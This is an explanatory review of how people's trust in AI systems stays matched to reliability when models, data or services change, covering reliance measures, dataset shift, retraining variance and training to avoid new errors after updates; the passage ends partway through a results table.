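# Trust in AI systems whose behaviour changes: causes, effects on joint work, and ways to keep trust matched to reliability

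## Trust, reliance and reliability: the terms and how they are measured

People who work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system must decide, often many times a day, whether to accept its output, check it or do the task themselves. They learn how to decide mostly from experience with the system. Researchers who study trust in AI examine how well people's expectations match what the system can do, and what happens to those expectations when the system changes. The field grew out of studies of autopilots, ships and factory controllers. Work on people who take advice from AI models surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

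Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical doctor. She chooses patients for a costly support programme by relying on a model that predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital after discharge. After a year she has learned that she can trust the model on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98 percent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about the new errors, so she may take the wrong action for some elderly patients because she no longer checks the predictions for them.

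Trust is a user's expectation that the AI will do a given task correctly, when the user stands to lose something if it does not. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects the output. Reliability is how often the AI is correct on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. In the doctor's case, reliability on elderly patients fell on the day of the update, while her trust and reliance stayed the same. Her trust had been calibrated, meaning it was high where reliability was high and low where it was low, but to stay calibrated it had to change when reliability changed. She now over-relies, which means she accepts incorrect output. Under-reliance is rejecting or needlessly redoing correct output.

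### Origins in research on automation

In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which often occur because designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. If one case in a thousand is dangerous and the alarm wrongly sounds in 1 percent of the safe ones, operators hear about ten false alarms for each real one. They used "abuse" to mean automating a function without regard to its effect on human performance, and argued that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

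*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

Earlier authors had variously defined trust as an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See defined it as an attitude, roughly that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour. They separated the two because an operator may trust the automation and still leave it off, either because she has no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out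 in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A researcher who records only whether the operator switched the machine on therefore cannot tell whether she trusted it.

Lee and See also described several ways in which trust can fail to match capability. When calibration is poor, the level of trust either exceeds what the automation can do (overtrust) or falls short of it (distrust). Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system's accuracy ranges from 50 to 99 percent across tasks and the user's trust hardly varies, resolution is poor. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions or modes instead of the whole system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability over time. The doctor's trust has good functional specificity, since she knew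 which patients the old model handled, but it lacks temporal specificity. It also rests only on past performance, which she observed in a model that is no longer running. Lee and See list two further bases for trust, an understanding of how the automation works and of why its designers built it, and they report that trust with only one basis can be fragile. They add that some people adjust their trust substantially when capability changes and others relatively little.

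### When accepting advice pays

How much trust is enough depends on the stakes. In a web-based game that Bansal and colleagues built for experiments with paid online workers, players label boxes as defective or not with the help of an AI adviser. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents. Doing the task oneself always gives the right label but earns nothing, to represent the time it takes. If the AI is right with probability *p*, accepting brings on average

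4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8, so a player should accept when the AI is right more than 80 percent of the time and do the work herself otherwise.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give the general form. Let a correct decision be worth 1, a wrong one cost β, and doing the task oneself cost λ in effort, and let *a* be the person's chance of getting it right alone. Accepting is worth *p* − β(1 − *p*) on average, and working alone is worth *a* − β(1 − *a*) − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

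*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

The game is the case *a* = 1, λ = 1 and β = 4, which gives 0.8 again. With the same λ and β, a person who would be right only 90 percent of the time should accept the AI's answer when it is at least 70 percent likely to be right. As β grows, the last term shrinks, so when mistakes carry a very large penalty, the saved effort hardly matters and the AI has to be about as accurate as the person. The derivation assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case. It also assumes that the person knows how likely the AI is to be right, which an unannounced update can make untrue.

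One overall level of trust is not enough to apply this rule. The adviser in the game starts out right on exactly 80 percent of the boxes, so a player who always accepts its advice earns nothing on average, as does one who never accepts it. But if all the errors fall on boxes that are both blue and square, a player who has noticed this can accept the advice on only the other 80 boxes in every hundred and earn 4 cents on each, or $3.20 in total.

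An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, and a user's mental model is their idea of where that boundary lies. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that a team's performance depends on this mental model as well as on the AI's accuracy. In its simplest form, a mental model is a function that labels each input "trust" or "do not trust". Real mental models are rougher because people build them from limited experience. Players in the study's game learned a boundary more easily when it involved few features and the errors inside it were not random.

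Suppose that 8 of every 100 patients are elderly and that the new model's two errors per hundred patients both fall among them. The model is then right on 98 percent of all patients but only 75 percent of the elderly. A doctor who goes by the overall figure accepts all the model's advice, since 98 percent is far above the 80 percent threshold set by the game's payoffs, but she would do better to decide for herself on elderly patients. If she also got into the habit of double-checking younger patients, she will probably keep doing so, although the new model no longer makes errors on them.

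A new error is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Engineers also call it a "negative flip" or "regression". An update is compatible if it introduces no new errors, because users can then still trust the AI wherever they trusted it before. Bansal and colleagues also define a weaker kind of compatibility, relative to a single user, which allows new errors in cases where that user did not trust the AI. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

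### How studies measure trust and reliance

Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire about the system as a whole. Others ask people how likely the AI is to be right in each case, which gives a number to compare with the break-even threshold. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues used both methods with 418 people in the United Kingdom in October 2025. Each participant judged 15 outputs of a skin-cancer classifier and filled in the 30-item Trust in AI Scale before and after. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, each with a different mix of right and wrong predictions. Which set they saw explained 6.8 percent of the variation in estimated accuracy and 6.4 percent in case-by-case trust, but only 0.2 percent in the final questionnaire score. The questionnaire therefore looks like a poor way to detect how an update affects trust.

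The same participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy on separate sliders. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants hardly distinguished between the concepts. This fits a definition of trust as an expectation of correctness, but is a problem for studies that define trust as more than that. Ventura and colleagues collected only ratings, so their data cannot show whether people would have acted on those ratings.

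Measuring reliance requires a record of users' decisions. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether reliance was appropriate. Eight reported the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the user's decision matches the AI's advice. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight under-reliance. The distinction matters because users with high agreement rates can behave very differently. In the following invented example, two users see the same 100 cases, of which the AI gets 90 right.

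| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (90 cases) | 81 accepted, 9 rejected | 89 accepted, 1 rejected |
| AI wrong (10 cases) | 9 accepted, 1 rejected | 1 accepted, 9 rejected |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance rate | 90% (9 of 10) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% (9 of 90) | 1% (1 of 90) |
| Earnings at the game's payoffs | $1.80 | $3.40 |

User A accepts nine in ten answers whether they are right or wrong, and so does not distinguish between them. The over-reliance rate shows this, but the agreement rate does not, because most of the AI's answers are right. However, the over-reliance rate is based on only the ten wrong answers, and with a model that is 98 percent accurate it would be based on two. Measuring over-reliance on a good model therefore requires many cases, or a selection with more errors than users would normally meet.

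Agreement is also a weak measure because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes, a user may agree with the AI simply because she had already reached the same answer herself. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, experimenters dealt with this by asking for the user's own answer first, then showing her the AI's and letting her revise. This lets them count how often users switch, but switching alone does not show good judgement. Ten of the studies therefore measured how often a user who was wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer (relative AI reliance). Nine measured how often a user who was right at first kept her answer despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Neither measure counts cases where the user and the AI make the same mistake from the start, whereas the ordinary over-reliance rate does.

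The two-step procedure, the usual way of measuring over-reliance, can also reduce it. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which people over-relied less on the AI when they had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. Figures from such experiments may well be too low for people who see the advice straight away. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis found that few tracked how reliance developed over time, which is necessary for studying updates.

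### Do the measures keep trust and reliance apart?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance differently but measure them in largely the same way. A typical experiment varies how trustworthy the AI is and counts how often users follow it. Some researchers report that count as trust and others as reliance. If they are right, a finding that "trust adapted" may show only that users followed the AI more or less often, for any of the reasons Lee and See gave for distinguishing trust from reliance.

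Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the most developed defence of measuring reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They think the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, is flawed because it judges decisions by their outcomes. A user who accepts advice that is 95 percent likely to be right counts as over-relying if it turns out to be wrong, even though accepting it was correct under the break-even rule. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff. They divide any shortfall from this ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss,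 which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 60 and the person in the other 40. Someone who could tell the cases apart would follow the AI 60 times and get all 100 right. Someone who follows it in 60 cases chosen at random would get about 52 right, fewer than the 60 they would get by always following it. Both have the same reliance level, so the entire loss is discrimination loss. The doctor's outdated mental model would produce mainly this kind of loss, since she may follow the new AI model about as often as she should, but for the wrong patients.

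The framework does not fully answer the objection, because it works from decisions and payoffs and does not measure trust as an attitude. A defender can add the case-by-case question to it. If a user says that the AI has a 60 percent chance of being right, but accepts its answer when the threshold for accepting is 80 percent, the data show low trust and high reliance. The objection seems right about studies that infer trust from acceptance alone, but it gives no reason to drop the distinction between trust and reliance.

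Benk and Sokol's second argument is that calibration presupposes that someone can say whether the AI was correct, and in many real decisions nobody can. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take in bad weather. It correctly recommends the shorter one, which turns out to have no shelter, and the hiker slips in the storm and is hurt. Whether she should have trusted the tool was a minor part of the decision, since she might have done better to wait or turn back. They reply that the decision-theoretic defence works only where the options and payoffs are already settled. That condition holds reasonably well for predicting a readmission, which the hospital can later check, but not for much of the advice that people now seek from chatbots. There may be no agreed reliability for trust in such advice to match, and an update can change the answers without anyone being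 able to say how many of the new ones are errors.

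## Why an AI system's behaviour changes: the theory

How often an AI system is right depends on the cases it receives, the people who use it, and the model and software that produce its answers. In the earlier example, a new model made the doctor's trust out of date. Her trust can also become out of date if her patients change while the model stays the same.

### Changes in the data

A developer trains and tests a classifier on pairs of an input *x*, such as a chest X-ray, and a correct answer *y* (the label), such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each pair. It equals P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*), which is how often each input occurs times how likely each answer is for that input. It also equals P(*y*) × P(*x* given *y*), which is how common each answer is times how likely each input is given that answer. Dataset shift occurs when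 the joint distribution of the data the model now receives differs from that of its training data. The main types of dataset shift differ in which of these four factors changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | What a developer can detect without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | The change in the inputs |
| Label shift | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | The change in the model's outputs, under conditions given below |
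| Concept drift | P(*y* given *x*) | P(*x*) | Nothing |

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training data contained no cartoons. Concept drift would occur if a hospital started visiting discharged patients at home. The same kinds of patients would leave the hospital, but fewer would come back, so a model trained on the old records would overestimate how many will return.

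Authors use these names inconsistently. Researchers who study data streams often call every kind of change "concept drift", as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. Others call a change in P(*x*) "virtual drift" and a change in P(*y* given *x*) "real drift", according to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023).

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) illustrate label shift with a hypothetical pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have the disease. For months the model predicts pneumonia in about 0.1 percent of patients, but in January it predicts it in 5 percent. They prove that the distribution of a model's outputs changes if and only if the distribution of true labels has changed. The theorem assumes that label shift is the only change,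 that the training data contain every class, and that the model separates the classes well enough for its table of error rates to be an invertible matrix.

The same reasoning gives the new rate of disease. Suppose the model flags 60 percent of patients with pneumonia and 0.04 percent of the others. If *q* is the share of patients who now have pneumonia, then 0.6*q* + 0.0004(1 − *q*) = 0.05, so *q* is about 8.3 percent. At this rate, a positive prediction in January is right about 99 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent in August. A negative prediction is now wrong for about one patient in 29, compared with one in 2,500. Users should therefore trust the model's positive answers more than before and its negative answers less, although the model is the same.

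A developer can detect that a model's inputs have shifted without knowing whether its accuracy has changed. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have a disease, that 45 of these cough, and that 15 of the 50 healthy patients cough too. A model that predicts the disease for everyone who coughs is right about 80 of the 100. Later, 78 in 100 patients cough, up from 60. If the disease has become more common and its symptoms are the same (label shift), 80 patients are ill and the model is right about 86. If coughing has become more common but a patient who coughs is as likely to be ill as before, and so is one who doesn't (covariate shift), the model is right about roughly 78. The developer cannot tell from the number of coughing patients whether accuracy has gone up or down.

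Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new unlabelled data unless assumptions about the shift determine P(*y* given *x*), the probability of each label given the input. They also offer a practical method for estimating accuracy. If a model is wrong on 10 percent of labelled test cases, the developer finds the confidence level below which 10 percent of those cases fall. The share of new cases below that level is the estimated error rate. On image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times more accurate than earlier ones, but their theorem implies that it must fail under some shifts.

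Pure concept drift is the worst case because the inputs look the same as before, and so do the outputs, which a fixed model computes from the inputs alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) concludes that no monitoring without labels can detect it, and in tests on two kinds of data its indicators showed exactly zero change. If P(*x*) changes at the same time, a monitor can detect that part of the change, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out. The developer still needs fresh labels to find out how accuracy has changed, and in the readmission example these arrive only after the hospital has waited to see which patients return.

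### Changes in who uses the system, and how

An unchanged model can become less reliable when the mix of people using it changes. Suppose 80 percent of requests come from a group for whom the model is right 95 percent of the time, and 20 percent from a group for whom it is right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. If the shares become 40 and 60 percent, accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 percent. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a change in the groups' proportions sub-population shift when the distribution within each group stays the same. A developer who records which group each request comes from can calculate the drop without new labels, as long as accuracy within each group has not changed.

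Under the payoffs in the box-labelling game described earlier, someone who accepts every answer earns an average of 2 cents per case before the change and nothing after it. Someone who accepts answers only for the first group earns 3 cents on each of those cases, both before and after. Trust stays calibrated when users judge each group separately rather than relying on the overall rate. A user who deals only with the first group will notice no change, even if the provider's overall figures fall by ten points.

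Users also respond to a model, and their responses become training data for the next one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) when each is measured on the data its own use produces.

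A biased coin in the paper illustrates the difference between the stable model and the optimal one. The input *x* is +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*x*. The actual probability is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. With μ and ε both 0.2 and a start at θ = 0, the predicted chance of heads for *x* = 1 goes from 50 percent to 70, 74 and 74.8, and settles at 75, which is then also the actual chance. The optimal model predicts 83 percent when the actual chance is 77. Its loss is lower because its more extreme predictions make the coin easier to predict. The stable model seems preferable for people who rely on the stated probabilities, because they match the actual ones.

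Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and if small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. It can also settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that a developer who also trains on data from earlier rounds can reach a stable model in a broader class of problems.

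All of these results are theorems about a simplified world in which the same AI model always produces the same data, no matter when it is used. Real users also change for reasons unrelated to the AI. Perdomo and colleagues started their experiments from a real data set but had to assume how people would respond.

Applying the theory to chatbots is more speculative. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of answers. If users give high ratings to confident answers, including wrong ones, the next model will produce more of them, and users will rate those in turn. This is a performative loop. Whether and where it would settle is conjecture, because the loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters and developers do not know how ratings respond to a change in the model.

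### Changes in the model

An updated model's accuracy equals the old model's accuracy, plus the errors it repairs, minus the new errors it introduces. A rise from 95 to 98 percent can come from repairing three errors per hundred cases and introducing none, or from repairing five and introducing two. Ordinary training does not favour the first outcome, because it minimises the average loss over all cases, and two models with the same average can be wrong on entirely different cases.

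In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Such models may still behave very differently on other data.

They explain the idea with a standard model of an epidemic, which has a transmission rate β and an infectious period of *D* days. Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, β − 1/*D*. The values β = 0.5 and *D* = 5 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so do β = 0.4 and *D* = 10. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but with the first, about 23 percent of the population is infected at once at the peak, and with the second, about 40 percent. The fitting procedure can return either pair, depending on its starting point.

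D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. The seed is the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On average, two copies gave different answers on 16 percent of the ordinary images and 51 percent of the images in ObjectNet, which show familiar objects in unusual settings.

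Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A hospital using that camera could therefore see the classifier's behaviour change after an update that looked harmless in testing.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) later trained 60,000 small image classifiers that differed only in the seed. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of models that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their success was almost entirely luck. He estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited data of the same kind, at 0.033 points. Retraining therefore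 changed which images these models got right but hardly changed how often they were right, and errors on different images were close to independent of one another.

Jordan's analysis uses a property called class-wise calibration. If 30 percent of retrained models label each image in a group "cat", then about 30 percent of those images are cats. For a task with two possible answers, this property implies how many new errors to expect after retraining. If a share *q* of retrained models give answer A in a particular case, A is right with probability *q*. A randomly chosen model is then wrong with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and two models disagree with the same probability. When an old and a new model disagree, one of them is right, so on average half of the disagreements are new errors, which the new model makes and the old one did not. A model with a 2 percent error rate, retrained with only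 the random seed changed, would therefore make new errors on about 1 percent of cases and correct about as many old ones, so its accuracy would stay about the same even though about half of its errors would be new.

This follows strictly from the property, but real models have it only approximately. The ResNet-50 copies were wrong on 24 percent of ImageNet and disagreed on 16 percent, whereas exact calibration would make the two figures equal. The next section covers experiments on retrained models that measure the rate of new errors directly.

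Jordan's results also support the central claim about underspecification. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches. Differences in overall quality between retrained models are mostly noise when the data resemble the training data, but can be real when they do not. Jordan does not know why shifted data have this effect. Unstable training can also produce real differences. When he adapted the language model BERT-Large to a new task many times, true accuracy varied by about 2 points.

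*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with five different seeds. Average loss fell throughout training, but the finished models differed more on rare words than they had before training. They agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the". If the pattern carries over to assistants, an update would change names and technical terms more than fluency, and users would find the change harder to notice. This is a conjecture, because the models had at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and the larger models in the study agreed more.

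### Where change can enter a language-model service

A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Anything that changes the scores or the text the model receives can therefore change the answer. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute the scores. The product layer around the weights includes the system prompt, default settings, memory handling, tools and routing.

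| Where the change enters | How it alters the output |
|---|---|
| Weights | New training changes the scores of all tokens, including on tasks that the developer did not mean to affect. |
| Feedback training | The developer adjusts the weights so that answers people rate highly become more likely. This can change tone, length and refusals as well as correctness. |
| System prompt | The provider puts instructions before the user's text, and every later token depends on them. An instruction to be brief can cut out useful intermediate steps. |
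| Default effort | This setting controls how much reasoning the model produces before it answers. Less reasoning is faster but often less accurate on hard tasks. |
| Memory handling | Software selects which earlier messages and reasoning go into the input. The model cannot use what the software leaves out. |
| Routing | Software sends each request to one of several models. A new rule can send the same question to a model with a different error boundary. |
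| Numerical precision | Coarser rounding shifts the scores slightly, which changes the chosen token when two scores are nearly equal. |

In spring 2026, changes to default effort, memory handling and the system prompt each made the coding assistant Claude Code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Programmers who called the models directly through Anthropic's developer interface saw no change. Building on a snapshot, a dated model version under a fixed name, protects a company from new weights but not from changes in the software around the model.

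Rounding can also change a model's answer. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that such differences can change which token the model chooses when the top probabilities are close. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the two answers can become very different.

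### Random variation and lasting change

An AI system can give different answers to the same question even when the system has not changed. Many services choose tokens partly at random. Even with this randomness switched off, answers can vary because the provider processes several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the hardware splits up long sums, and therefore the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers the changing load on the servers the main reason nearly all such services give varying answers. Engineers can remove this source of variation by using calculations that add in the same order whatever the batch size.

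Other numerical changes are lasting. A provider may switch to lower precision to save money, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites work that compares outputs to detect such a switch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that new graphics processors, drivers or software libraries can also change the low-level arithmetic, so a service can change slightly even if its operator changes neither the model nor the prompt.

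Random variation comes from drawing repeatedly from one distribution of answers, while a lasting change alters the distribution. Suppose a system answers a certain question correctly 80 percent of the time. In ten tries, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a drop from eight one day to six the next could easily be chance. In 1,000 tries, the standard deviation is about 13, so a drop from 800 to 600 would be clear evidence of a lasting change. Auditors can repeat a question that often, but a single user rarely asks it even ten times, so a few bad answers in a row are weak evidence that the system has changed.

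## Experiments on retrained models: new errors and training against them

Researchers can count new errors without involving users by running the old and new models on the same labelled cases and comparing their answers case by case. For example, the old model might be right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the new model might correct 80 of the old errors but make 50 new ones.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
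|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 20 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 93 percent. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, is 850/900, or about 0.94. The rate of new errors is 5 percent of all 1,000 cases, or 5.6 percent of the 900 that the old model got right. Researchers use both versions, but only the second always equals one minus the compatibility score. Backward Compatibility ML's *Project Overview*, the guide to an open-source library for comparing model versions, adds a measure of the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. In the example, it is 20 of 70, or 29 percent.

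Under the payoffs of the box-labelling game, a user who had learned which 900 cases to accept earned 900 × 4 cents, or $36. If she accepts the same 900 after the update, she earns only 850 × 4 − 50 × 16 cents, or $26, because the new model gets 50 of them wrong, even though it is more accurate overall. She gains nothing from the 80 corrections until she notices them. A later section describes how players of the game coped with such an update.

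An older measure, prediction churn, is the share of cases on which two versions give different answers. If the 1,000 cases were yes-or-no questions, churn would be 13 percent, because it also counts the errors that the new version corrected. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trace the study of new errors to work on churn by Milani Fard and colleagues (2016).

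### How many new errors retraining produces

Retraining produces new errors even when only the random seed changes. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Each was right on 78.3 percent of the test images, but they differed on 10.4 percent, which implies new errors on about 5.2 percent. For two copies of the smaller ResNet-18, with error rates of 30.24 and 30.29 percent, they measured new errors on 6.44 percent of the images, about a fifth of the second copy's errors. The calculation in the previous section gave one half, but it assumed two possible answers and perfect class-wise calibration. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker classifier, with ResNet-152 caused new errors on about 3 percent of the images.

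Bansal and colleagues studied updates that add training data. They trained a first model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They used three data sets (whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will fail to repay, whether a patient will die in hospital) and two kinds of model, logistic regression and a small neural network. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

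| Model | Data set | AUC, old model | AUC, new model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital deaths | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Hospital deaths | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

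The second model performed better than the first in every case, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The update was extreme, since few developers would release a model trained on 200 examples and then train its successor on 25 times as much data. The experiment shows that better performance does not guarantee compatibility, but it is a poor guide to how compatible ordinary updates are.

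The lowest score is also hard to interpret, because this update preserved only 40 percent of the old model's correct answers, while flipping a coin on yes-or-no questions would preserve half. If the old model was right on 70 percent of patients, the new model would make new errors on 42 percent of all patients and could be right on at most 58 percent. AUC can rise while accuracy falls, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients and ignores the cut-off above which the model predicts death. Part of the incompatibility may therefore come from a change in how many patients score above the cut-off.

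Published updates of language models are a more realistic test. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the new models got wrong 24.7 to 29.3 percent of the questions the old models had answered correctly, giving compatibility scores of 0.71 to 0.75. Overall accuracy still rose in four of the five updates. For example, Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 questions correctly. Its successor, Qwen3, got 365 of these wrong but scored 2.1 points higher overall.

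The rate was much lower where the old model was reliable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 problems its predecessor had solved, or 2.6 percent. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions where the models did little better than chance, the five updates got wrong 29 to 47 percent of the questions their predecessors had answered correctly. Many of those earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which no user could have learned to trust, so a low compatibility score on a hard test is weak evidence of damage to trust.

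Sheng and Lu had each model answer each question once, with random token choice switched off. They also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode. They cite Cacioli (2026), who considers repeated sampling more reliable. The rates may differ for the much larger models behind commercial assistants, especially those that reason at length before answering.

### Penalising new errors

Bansal and colleagues proposed a change to the training objective that makes new errors more costly. Let *y* be 1 if the true answer to a yes-or-no question is yes and 0 if it is no, and let *p* be the new model's probability of yes. The ordinary log loss (which the paper prints without its minus sign) is

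*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

If the true answer is yes, *p* = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and *p* = 0.4 a loss of 0.92. The old model does not appear in the formula, so Bansal and colleagues add a penalty *D*, which they call dissonance. It equals *L* on cases the old model got right and zero on all others. Training then minimises

*L* + λ*D*,

where the developer chooses the weight λ. With λ = 2, the answer *p* = 0.4 costs 2.75 if the old model was right and 0.92 if it was wrong. In effect, each case that the old model got right counts 1 + λ times.

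They also tried two penalties based on imitation. Both replace the true answer *y* in the formula with *q*, the old model's probability of yes, so the penalty is lowest when *p* = *q*. The "imitation" version applies to every case, and "strict imitation" only to cases the old model got right. Both gave worse trade-offs than the direct penalty. Imitation trains the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes. Strict imitation avoids that, but if the old model gave the right answer a probability of only 60 percent, the penalty still pulls the new model towards 60 percent. Such low probabilities are common when the old model was trained on 200 examples.

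Developers can train the model with several values of λ and plot performance against compatibility. In tests with logistic regression, the curves were fairly flat in their first half and then steep, so compatibility could at first be raised with little loss of performance. Underspecification may explain this shape, since many models perform about equally well and a small λ can steer training towards the more compatible ones. Raising compatibility beyond that point requires giving up real improvements. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) recommends that developers who find the loss too large explain to users how the model has changed.

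### Imitation in image classifiers

Yan and colleagues tested a penalty of the same form as a baseline for deep networks and came to a different conclusion about imitation. Their own method, focal distillation, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for each training image,

[α + β × (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] × distance,

where the distance measures how far the two models' outputs differ. The new model thus imitates the old one everywhere, but more closely where the old one was right. The results below are for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the old model's error rate was 30.24 percent (26.07 percent for the ensemble).

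| How the new model was trained | Error rate | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 30.29% | 6.44% |
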